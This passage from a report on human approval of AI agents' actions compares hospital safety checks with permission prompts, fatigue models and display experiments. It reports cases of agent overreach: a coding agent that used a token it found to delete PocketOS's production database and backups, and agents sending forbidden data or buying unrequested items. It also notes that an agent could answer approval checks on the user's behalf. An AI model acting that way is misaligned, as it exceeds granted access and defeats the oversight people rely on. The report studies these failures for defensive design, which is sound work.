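In Turan's model, an automated guard gives each action that the agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run without review, and the guard escalates the rest, meaning that it sends them to a person. Lowering the threshold escalates more actions. The person's reliability, *r*, is the chance of stopping a dangerous action that reaches them, and it depends on *ℓ*, the number of requests they have reviewed so far:

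r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before their reliability starts to drop. The slope is how much reliability falls with each further request, which Turan sets at 0.02. Reliability can't fall below *r_min*, which is 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action up to the 25th request, half of them at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

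A dangerous action can get through because the guard let it run without review or because a tired reviewer approved it. Lowering the guard's threshold for requesting review reduces the first kind of error but gives the reviewer more requests. For example, a reviewer might have a 90% chance of stopping a dangerous action that arrives as the 30th request. If a lower threshold put 20 harmless requests ahead of it, it would be the 50th, and the chance might fall to 50%. The lower threshold helps overall only if the extra requests include enough dangerous actions that would otherwise have run without review, and a tired reviewer may stop only a few of those.

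Turan tested the model on 125 agent actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases. Of the 125, 83 were dangerous, meaning Turan had labelled them as needing approval or a block.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions escalated at the best threshold | Dangerous actions that get through at that threshold | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
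| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops about 36 of the 83 dangerous actions when shown all 125 actions, but about 48 when shown only 80 of them. When Turan left fatigue out and weighed only false alarms against missed dangers, the best policy was to escalate almost everything, so the advice to escalate less depends on the assumption about fatigue.

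Turan acknowledges that the drop in reviewers' reliability under load is an assumption. The model contains no measurements of people, and if reliability didn't fall with load, escalating everything would always catch the most. The model also generously assumes that a fresh reviewer never misses, whereas most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. The best escalation rate also depends on how well the guard sorts actions, so nobody should adopt 64% as a setting.

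Turan's model does not account for time pressure. It counts requests rather than minutes, so 25 reviews in ten minutes tire the reviewer as much as 25 spread over a day, and breaks do not reduce fatigue. Real reviewers presumably recover. Mitchell and colleagues propose dividing oversight of long or high-stakes tasks into shifts so that reviewers can rest. In Turan's model, each handover would reset *ℓ* to zero, though a fresh reviewer would also know less about what the agent had been doing.

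The model does provide a list of things to measure. In the clinic study by Ancker's team, clinicians who saw more reminders per visit accepted fewer of them. That result is consistent with a falling curve, but it can't be used to estimate the capacity or the slope for someone approving an agent's commands. An experimenter could estimate both by placing seeded tests at different points in a session.

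### An hour of approvals

Approval requests can take up more than half of a reviewer's working time, even if the reviewer never tires. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports median decision times of 16.3 seconds with a conventional prompt and 33.2 seconds with a display that explains the action's consequences. At those speeds, a user who receives 60 requests an hour from an agent or a small group of agents would spend about 16 minutes of each hour deciding with the conventional prompt, or about 33 minutes with the explanatory display.

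If the user then runs twice as many agents, the requests double as well.

| Requests an hour | Review time at 16.3 seconds each | Review time at 33.2 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 120 | 33 minutes | 66 minutes |

Slower reviews no longer fit into the hour, even for a user who does nothing else. Faster reviews still fit, but they now take as long in total as the slower ones did before. To keep spending only 16 minutes an hour on approvals, a user has to cut each decision to about eight seconds. Each request then gets less thought because there are more requests, even though nobody has decided that they deserve less.

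These totals are probably too low, because a few very long decisions raise the average above the median and the calculation leaves out the time needed to resume other work after each interruption. Corrections also add review time. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed felt they had to review an agent's code again after each fix they requested, because the agent might have changed something else. But 60 requests an hour is an assumed rate, and a user with a few sensible allow-rules would see far fewer.

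*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the general risks of running many agents (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026).

A hospital nurse must give patients their drugs at set times and can't turn down a seventh patient, but an agent can wait all afternoon for approval. It usually sends no further requests for that task while it waits, so the queue can't grow without limit. The agents stand idle, though, which defeats the purpose of having them. The user can in principle run fewer, but that choice may not be the user's. One developer in Wu and colleagues' survey complained that the AI added more work than it saved, then continued, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it."

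## Hard stops, re-entry and second checks

If people skip a check because skipping is easier, designers can make the gate harder to pass by requiring, for example, a telephone call, a typed answer or a second person's agreement. Hospitals have tried all of these, some in large randomised trials. The extra effort slows safe actions as well as dangerous ones, so a fair test has to count the harm from delay as well as the errors prevented.

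### A block that takes a telephone call to lift

Warfarin, a blood thinner, can cause serious bleeding in patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010), in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to a new alert that blocked orders for the combination or to standard practice, in which a pharmacist telephoned the prescriber about the risk. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, quote the alert, which described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" and told prescribers with such a need to contact the pharmacy.

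The researchers counted a response as the desired one if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57.2% of the alerts (111 of 194), compared with 13.5% of the control group's orders that would have triggered an alert (20 of 148). Only 55 clinicians triggered the 194 alerts, about 3.5 each, so many were presumably repeat attempts at the same order. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

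The ethics board stopped the trial after six months because the alert had disrupted four patients' treatment. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it for prevention. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. None of the four patients' records showed an infection or clot that the disruptions could have caused. The alerts had involved 52 patients, so one in 13 had necessary treatment delayed or omitted. The board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical because its members were so sure the alert would work that withholding it from the control group seemed wrong.

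The 57.2% may include some of the harm, since a doctor who gave up on an antibiotic the patient needed would count as a success. About 300 patients a year at the hospitals receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, according to Penn Medicine, the hospitals' parent organisation. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that they can't tell whether the alert did more good than harm, because they don't know how many patients who took both drugs went on to bleed. The hospitals went back to telephone calls from pharmacists.

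Other hard stops have done better. Powers and colleagues at Yale reviewed 32 papers on them in 2018. Bresnick reports in *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* that 11 of the 15 studies that measured how care was delivered found an improvement, as did half of those that measured patients' health. Three of four direct comparisons favoured hard stops over soft stops, which let the user continue after entering a reason. But no study compared how often the two kinds of alert harmed patients. A later review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, found support from randomised trials only for alerts that interrupt the prescriber, and repeated the warning about delayed treatment.

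A hard stop could block an AI agent from deleting a company's main database until the user has phoned the person who runs the database. No published study appears to have tested such a gate with real users. Delays like those that ended the Philadelphia trial would cause harm less often here, because deleting a database is usually less urgent than treating an infection. Some agent tasks are urgent, though, such as repairing a crashed server.

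Calls would take more time, though. If a call takes five minutes and an agent sends 60 requests an hour, calling about every request would take five hours for each hour the agent works. If only one request in 100 needs a call, the calls take three minutes an hour. A faster agent makes the problem worse because it sends more requests and loses more work for each minute it waits, while each call still takes five minutes.

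Companies may also notice the delay more than the benefit. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers largely judge agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. Those measures include the delay from a five-minute call but not the deletion it prevented.

### Making people give a reason

The Philadelphia researchers also tested a gate that took less effort to pass. Patients on warfarin can bleed if they take anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, and the hospital's software already showed a passive alert about this. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) assigned 1,963 clinicians to either that alert or a custom one that required a response. According to the trial's registration, University of Pennsylvania's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal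 Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, prescribers had to pause and enter a specific reason for overriding the custom alert. The researchers expected this to make prescribers significantly less likely to order the two drugs together.

Clinicians gave up the order after 25% of the custom alerts (114 of 464) and 28% of the passive ones (154 of 560). The adjusted odds ratio for inappropriate ordering was 1.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 2.16. The trial showed no sign that the custom alerts worked better, though the interval doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

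The two trials began in the same month and had almost the same number of clinicians, but they involved different drugs, and only one of the control groups saw an alert. It is therefore safer to compare each alert with its own control group than to attribute the gap between 57% and 25% to the telephone call. The block raised the desired response by 44 percentage points, while the demand for a reason didn't raise it at all. The most likely explanation is that a doctor can type a reason in seconds and then continue as planned, whereas a call takes longer and involves someone who may object.

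People don't always fill in mandatory fields truthfully. Bresnick describes a hospital system that required doctors to complete a pain assessment. Many rushed through it, even when this made the records inaccurate and contradictory. In one study, researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered a hard stop. In another, clinicians avoided a note template that required them to state the purpose of chemotherapy, and the hard stop did not make them record it more often. Where users accepted hard stops, researchers credited consultation and quick responses to feedback, and in one study the rarity of the alerts.

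In the warfarin and antibiotic trial, clinicians could also get past the block by typing that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, and no pharmacist checked whether this was true. They used this route for only seven alerts. That may not reflect greater honesty, because the alert's published wording mentions only the telephone call, and many clinicians may not have known about the other route.

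An agent's permission prompt could likewise ask the user to explain why an action is safe. The closest test so far used AI-written plans for writing tasks. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review five plans and the drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind one of the steps. A second group had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

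Participants who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and those who considered a failed step accepted the most. These two groups differed by a statistically significant amount, but neither differed significantly from the people who clicked "Proceed". Participants still rated the question about a failed step as more helpful than the one about assumptions.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance the most. Their adjusted analysis appears to contradict this, since people who got that question had less than half the control group's odds of judging a plan accurately. But that analysis also reverses their raw results on which tasks people found harder, so they may have coded accuracy backwards in it. If so, the assumptions question did beat the plain button. Until somebody resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

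Its questions also had no wrong answers, so participants could get past them by picking any option. Other research on making people think before they accept an AI's advice has had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites work in which such methods reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did, but it also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three of these methods failed.

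Another problem is that the user can ask the agent to write the reason. A fast agent would supply a convincing one, and the record would look better than if the user had typed "fine".

### Typing the patient's identity

A doctor with several charts open can easily order a drug for the wrong patient. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) tested two ways to prevent this in a trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one group confirmed the patient's displayed name, gender and age with a single click, another had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before they could open the order screen, and a control group did neither.

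The click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16% (odds ratio 0.84, 95% interval 0.72 to 0.98), and re-entry reduced them by about 40% (0.60, 0.50 to 0.71). The researchers counted orders that a clinician withdrew and then placed for a different patient, so the figures leave out mistakes that nobody noticed.

A click is the same for every patient, so a doctor can click without thinking about who the patient is. Suppose a doctor means to order a drug for a 71-year-old man but has opened a 34-year-old woman's chart. A click would let the order through. If the doctor instead has to re-enter the patient's details and types those of the intended patient, "male, 71" won't match the chart. If the doctor copies the details from the chart, they have to read "female, 34" and may notice the mistake. Re-entry fails if the doctor copies the details without taking them in, which may be one reason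 it prevented fewer than half of the errors.

Re-entry also takes longer than a click, so part of the benefit may come from the pause. Adelman's trial can't separate the effect of the pause from that of re-entry itself. Other hospitals have tried related designs. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) compares its results with Adelman's and with those of a team led by Green, which made clinicians wait 2.5 seconds before they could close a prompt to verify the patient.

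| Gate | Time added to each session | Fall in wrong-patient orders |
|---|---|---|
| One click (Adelman and colleagues) | Not reported | 16% |
| Box with a forced wait (Green) | At least 2.5 seconds | 30%, short-term |
| Re-entry in an emergency department | 6.2 seconds, or 4.0 with practice | 35% over eight weeks |
| Re-entry (Adelman and colleagues) | 6.6 seconds | 41% |

The gates that took longer prevented more errors, but the studies took place in different hospitals, and only the two results from Adelman's trial come from a direct comparison. The emergency department's project lasted eight weeks, too short to show whether people would eventually type the details as automatically as they click.

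Before the trial, clinicians placed about 58 wrong-patient orders in every 100,000, according to Columbia University. A 41% reduction would prevent about 24 of them. If every order needed its own 6.6-second re-entry, clinicians would spend about 183 extra hours on 100,000 orders, or nearly eight hours for each error prevented. The actual time is lower because one session can include several orders. Whether re-entry is worth the time depends mostly on how many harmful mistakes it prevents that clinicians would not have noticed themselves, which the trial didn't measure.

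Displaying the patient's photograph may reduce wrong-patient orders without adding work for the clinician. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of a wrong-patient order in a children's hospital system when the record included a photograph. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, which covers more than 2.5 million orders, also found a significant reduction. Neither study assigned photographs at random, and patients who have one may differ from those who don't. For instance, staff may have had no time to photograph the most urgent cases. But if the association is causal, showing clinicians a photograph may reduce these errors about as much as making them type does.

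### Typing the name of a database

For AI agents, re-entry would naturally mean making the user type the name of whatever the agent is about to delete. No published experiment appears to have made users type anything to approve an agent's action. Hossain and colleagues tested four approval displays on 80 volunteers, but varied the information on the screen rather than the effort needed to approve. Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* only had to allow or deny each action.

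If the prompt displays "customers-production" above an empty box, the user can copy the name without considering whether it is the right database. A stricter prompt would hide the name, ask the user which database the agent should delete, and compare the answer with the agent's command. A user who thought the agent was removing a test copy would type the test copy's name, and the program would block the deletion. A similar question could have exposed the misunderstanding about the old branches if the user had answered "the ones on my laptop". The stricter prompt would also block deletions the user wanted if they misremembered the name.

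At Adelman's 6.6 seconds each, re-entry for 60 requests an hour would take less than seven minutes, much less time than telephone calls would. But Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, note that a single coding task can trigger dozens of prompts, and a user who had to type a name at each one would have a strong reason to turn the prompts off. Re-entry makes more sense for the few actions that nobody can undo.

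It also works only if a person does the typing. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, along with the backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records an outage of 30 hours. The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on a developer's machine. Abdelwahab explains on the blog of Railway, which hosted the database, that the agent used the token to send a deletion request directly to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it instructions. Railway carried out the request at once, as it would have for any other program.

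The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* reports PocketOS's complaint that Railway should have required more protection, such as making someone type the name of the thing being deleted or sending a confirmation email. Typing the name would probably not have helped, because the agent was already writing the deletion request and could have filled in one more field. An email would have worked better if the agent couldn't read the inbox. A nurse or doctor has to pass a re-entry check in person, but an agent with access to the same interface as its user can answer for the user.

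### A second person

A second nurse's check of a high-risk drug can be independent or primed. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the order without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse gives the answer ("that's five milligrams, isn't it?") and the second confirms it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out that a hospital's records can show a completed check in either case, and in the barcode studies they could show one even when the second nurse had not looked.

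Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses at a children's hospital and found that nearly all the required double checks were primed rather than independent. They found no clear link between the primed checks and fewer errors. Because so few checks were independent, the study provides little evidence about how well independent checks work.

The wider evidence has the same gap. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues as showing that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, doesn't reduce medication errors. According to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, the review concluded only that there was insufficient evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one. Most of the studies it compared had not established whether the checks were independent. One older comparison did favour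 double-checking, with 2.12 errors per 1,000 drugs against 2.98 for single checks, according to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*. The difference is less than one error per 1,000 drugs, and the researchers doubted that it mattered clinically.

Simulations help explain why the second person catches so little. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were already present when the nurses did their double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. The nurses checked the step containing the error in 14 cases but didn't notice it, and they didn't check that step in the other 15. Participants in *Opioid Room of Horrors* completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. Both exercises were artificial, and resuscitations are unusually rushed, but they suggest that the second person often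 doesn't re-examine the work.

For agents, a second check would mean that two people have to approve a dangerous action. If each reviewer independently has a chance *c* of refusing it, and either can block it, the pair stops a share of

1 − (1 − c)²

Two independent reviewers would stop about 25% of dangerous commands at the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, and 75% at a 50% catch rate. If the second reviewer just follows the first, the pair does no better than one person, and it could do worse because each may leave the careful reading to the other. If sharing the job halved each reviewer's catch rate to 6.8%, the pair would stop about 13%, slightly less than one reviewer working alone.

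Real reviewers are unlikely to be fully independent. Two developers who don't know what `python3 setup.py` runs will both miss the same danger. The prompt also primes them by showing the agent's proposed command before either has thought about what the agent should do. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. To make the check independent, the second reviewer could first read the user's original request and write down which files or systems the agent should be allowed to change. The program would show the command only after that.

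Two reviewers who can each block an action would also block more harmless ones, because even attentive reviewers will often disagree. Turan found that reviewers agreed only moderately about which of 125 agent actions were risky, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

No published experiment appears to have measured two-person approval of agents' actions. Designs for multiple approvals exist, but they don't always involve two people. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes that when an agent acts for a customer, a payment should need signatures from the agent and from either the customer or an underwriter who insures the transaction. If the underwriter signs, the customer doesn't have to look at the payment.

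A second reviewer also has to be available. At 60 requests an hour, two people who each took 16 seconds per request would together spend more than half an hour on every hour of the agent's work. The agent would have to wait for both to respond, even if one was in a meeting. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles to double-checking in nursing. *Medical error in neonatal units* notes that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices recommends using independent double checks selectively so that they don't become a ritual. The same advice seems right for agents, since a company could probably find two attentive people to review a few database deletions a week but not every command.

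### Delaying the effect instead of the agent

Railway responded to the PocketOS deletion by making deletions through its API reversible, rather than by adding an approval step. Its website had already kept deleted storage for 48 hours before erasing it permanently, and Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the API would now do the same. The agent gets an immediate answer and continues with its task, while the data remain recoverable during that period.

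This largely removes what makes hard stops and second checks unattractive for fast agents. The wait no longer grows with the number of requests, and nobody has to judge a command before seeing its effects. It also applies to every program that uses Railway's API, including an agent that has found a token its user didn't mean to give it.

Somebody still has to notice the deletion within 48 hours. That is likely when a company's main database disappears, but less likely for an archive that people open once a year. The delay also doesn't prevent an outage, because the application stops working as soon as its data are gone. It can't help with actions that take effect outside the company's control, such as sending a customer's records to the wrong address.

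## Fewer and better-informed decisions

Hard stops, re-entry and second checks all take more of the reviewer's time at each gate. Designers can instead ask for fewer decisions, or show the reviewer more about what each action will do. Fewer requests should raise the examination term in the formula for what a gate stops, because each request gets more attention. Better information should raise the recognition term.

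### Grading alerts by severity

When a prescribing system interrupts doctors the same way for deadly and trivial drug combinations, the interruption doesn't show which alerts deserve attention. Tiering means grading the alerts and interrupting only for the serious ones. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) describes three tiers used at Partners Health Care in Boston. In the top tier, the prescriber must give up one of the two drugs. In the middle tier, the prescriber can keep both but must give a reason. Bottom-tier alerts appear as information on the prescribing screen and need no response.

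In one year, 31 primary care practices generated 16,603 interaction alerts under this scheme. Only 73 were in the top tier and 3,770 in the middle one, and the remaining 77% interrupted nobody. Prescribers accepted 46% of the middle-tier alerts, more than the 10% to 20% that reviews of override rates imply. But Paterno's study had no untiered practices for comparison.

In *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) compared two teaching hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Only one hospital graded the alerts by severity. The researchers reviewed 31,876 alerts at that hospital and 39,474 at the other.

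| Severity of the interaction | Accepted at the tiered hospital | Accepted at the untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderate | 29% | 10% |

The 100% figure doesn't measure attention, because the tiered hospital used hard stops for the most severe alerts, which prescribers could not override. The moderate alerts are more informative, and they account for nearly all of the difference in overall compliance (29% against 10%). *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide that presents nearly the same figures, suggests that prescribers at the tiered hospital had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them.

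That explanation is plausible, but with only one hospital of each kind, any difference between their doctors, patients or screens would look like an effect of tiering. Such differences can be large. Prescribers at the primary care practices, which used a similar scheme in the same year, accepted middle-tier alerts 17 percentage points more often than prescribers at the tiered hospital. That difference is nearly as large as the 19-point gap between the two hospitals.

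A related change at a hospital in Baltimore helped much less. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports that the hospital stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity in January 2014 and kept the severe ones. Among orders that triggered a single alert, the number of interaction alerts fell from 19,217 in the five months before the change to 4,461 in the five months after, but acceptance rose only from 2.1% to 3.9%. That rise may have nothing to do with attention, because the earlier figure includes both intermediate and severe alerts, and prescribers may always have accepted a larger share of the severe ones.

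If the change had freed up attention, prescribers should also have responded more to other alerts. But they accepted 7.7% of duplicate-order alerts both before and after, and their acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. One possible reason is that the hospital kept many alerts that were of little use. Duplicate-order alerts made up 77% of the remaining single alerts, and they appeared whenever a patient had received the same drug in the previous 24 hours. The interaction alerts were also hard to understand, because they named two categories of drug and the prescriber had to click "Details" to see which drugs were involved.

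Calling an alert severe doesn't make people accept it, either. At a large teaching hospital in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions. Most of these overrides were probably reasonable, since pharmacists who reviewed overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. One pairing of two kinds of blood thinner caused almost half of the alerts. Part of the problem is that the companies that supply the severity grades don't know the patient. According to *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, they have to grade each interaction for a generic situation, and there is no consensus on how many levels of severity to use.

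The best evidence for showing fewer alerts comes from nine Dutch intensive care units, which switched in random order to a system that gave alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. After adjustment, the number of high-risk combinations that patients received fell by 12% (95% interval 5% to 18%). This measures the drugs patients received, which matters more than how doctors responded to the alerts. However, four of the nine units had shown no interaction alerts before, so the switch added alerts there.

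A tiered gate for an AI agent might let it read files freely, list ordinary edits in a side panel, and hold any deletion on a shared server until the user answers. Deciding what belongs in each tier is difficult. All 73 top-tier alerts in the Boston practices came from 21 pairs of drugs, a list short enough for a committee to review one by one. Nobody can write such a list for an agent's commands, because the same command can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another. Deleting a branch hardly matters in a practice project, and `python3 setup.py` could belong in any tier.

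Something therefore has to judge each case as it comes up. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried this with an agent that takes a patient's history, orders tests and submits a diagnosis. The same model then looks at the evidence again, with the diagnosis hidden, and scores whether the evidence is enough to support a diagnosis. The system accepts the diagnoses in the highest-scoring half of cases and sends the rest to a clinician.

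On 551 cases of common acute illness, the agent got 84% right, and 98.9% right in the accepted half. Only three of its 88 wrong diagnoses were in that half. Clinicians would review the other 85, so about 31% of the diagnoses they saw would be wrong, compared with 16% if they reviewed everything. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so this might help clinicians catch them as well as halve their work, but that is a guess because no clinicians took part. The method also saved no work where the agent was weak. On a benchmark that covered many specialties, the agent got 48% right, and the system sent every case to a clinician.

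### One plan instead of many steps

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see and 3% of single permission requests, according to Anthropic. Plans probably get more scrutiny because the user has just asked for something and can compare the plan with what they had in mind. The plan is also in ordinary language, and changing it is easy because the agent hasn't started yet. A user who refuses a command partway through a task has to work out what the command does and may leave the task unfinished.

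But many of these objections may have nothing to do with safety, especially if people choose plan mode for larger or vaguer tasks. Nobody has published the relevant figure, which is the share of dangerous plans that users reject.

Rejecting a plan also doesn't necessarily remove the danger in it. Suppose ten plans in 1,000 contain a dangerous step, and users reject 39% of all plans for reasons of taste. They would reject about four of the ten dangerous plans by chance. If the agent then changes only what the user complained about, the dangerous step stays in the next version, which the user approves. Users could therefore reject 39% of plans without stopping any of the dangerous steps.

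A plan can also leave out the detail that makes it dangerous. A plan to "tidy up old branches" wouldn't show that the branches are on the server, and the agent might not write the actual command until much later. Because one approval can cover dozens of actions, missing a problem in a plan may do more damage than missing one in a single prompt.

An experiment could measure detection by planting dangerous steps in some plans and counting how many users object to them. Ghosh and colleagues did something similar with their faulty plans for writing tasks, where a missed error meant a worse draft.

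### Where to put the checks in a long task

Users can also check an agent partway through its work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. When the final result was wrong, the participants usually reviewed the steps from the start until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that point. One participant said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

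The researchers turned this pattern into a model that schedules checks so as to minimise the total time. In simplified form, the expected time from one check to the end of the task is:

time to check + chance of no error × time for the remaining steps + chance of an error × (time to find, explain and redo it + time for the remaining steps)

If each step of a ten-step task takes 20 seconds and has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo nine steps, which takes three minutes. With a check after step 5, it redoes four steps in 80 seconds. If the mistake comes at step 9, the early check finds nothing, and the agent redoes two steps either way. The model works backwards from the last step, weights the time lost to each possible mistake by how likely that mistake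 is, and picks the set of checks with the lowest expected time.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. The average task took 229 seconds with scheduled checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds it took with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the scheduled checks. They saved about 29% of the time when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it went wrong late. Each scheduled check took 38% less time than a check at the end because there were fewer steps to review.

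These results are about time and may not apply to safety. The model assumes that a user who checks will notice a mistake, but the first eight people failed to identify one in five of the 40 tasks they supervised. It also assumes that the agent can redo the work, which is true of a wrong item in a shopping cart but not of a deleted branch that nobody backed up. The researchers suggest that future designs could require a check before any high-stakes action, however reliable the agent seems.

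The experiment compared several checks with one, so it supports adding checks to an agent that rarely asks. Coding agents have the opposite problem, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent that asks at every step starts asking less often.

This kind of scheduling is less useful in hospitals because nurses can't take back a dose once a patient has swallowed it. A nurse who scanned only every fifth dose would find some mistakes too late to do anything except monitor the patient.

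### Showing what an action will do

Even a well-timed prompt fails if it leaves out what the user needs to know. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. Only the file's history shows that it contains the raw rows, which the user told the agent not to send.

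The researchers tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer received 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instructions.

| Display | What it shows | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | The description and the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
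| Full log | All of that, the user's original instructions, and every earlier event in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked consequences | The same facts as the log, with the relevant events joined into one statement of their effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the linked display shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the auditor would receive it. The display doesn't flag this as a violation, so the user still has to compare the agent's actions with the original instructions, which appear on the same screen.

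Unsafe approvals fell by 31 percentage points from the first display to the last, which is unlikely to be chance even with 20 people in each group. Most of that drop came from giving people more facts, and the evidence that linking the facts also helps is much weaker. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the linked display than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so there may be no benefit. Each group approved seven of 30 requests in which the violation depended on a chain of several steps, where a summary should help most. The evidence that linking saves time is slightly better, at about five seconds per decision compared with the log.

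The linked display still took twice as long as the conventional prompt. It also made people more suspicious of safe requests, and they refused 14.2% of them instead of 8.3%. If these rates carried over, a developer who answered 60 requests an hour, nearly all of them safe, would wrongly refuse eight or nine instead of five.

People may also pay less attention to any of these displays at work. Even with the conventional prompt, the volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. The two groups judged different requests in different situations. Half of the requests shown to the volunteers were unsafe, each volunteer made only 12 decisions, and judging requests was their whole task. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that people who rarely meet a violation may behave differently.

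A display like this can only be as reliable as the software behind it, which has to record where the contents of every file came from. In a separate test, that software detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported six as uncertain. The user would have received no warning about the seven it missed, and perhaps a reassuring summary. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the experiment didn't test whether people would catch a wrong one.

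For the old branches, a useful display would list the branches that matched the pattern and who had last worked on each. The user could then see, for example, that three belonged to a colleague, without working out what the pattern matched.

Drug alerts suggest a limit to this approach. Many state the consequence, but prescribers who already know the risk still override them. More information should help most when the reviewer lacks it, which is more likely for a developer looking at an opaque command than for a doctor renewing a familiar prescription.

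### Rules that users write in advance

Users could also settle some questions before the agent starts, when they have more time to think. Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised an agent through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's requests and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

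One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For another 44, an automated reviewer allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven that were overreach, to the user. The remaining 35 people set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| How the group decided | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Total time per person |
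|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review, then prompts | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
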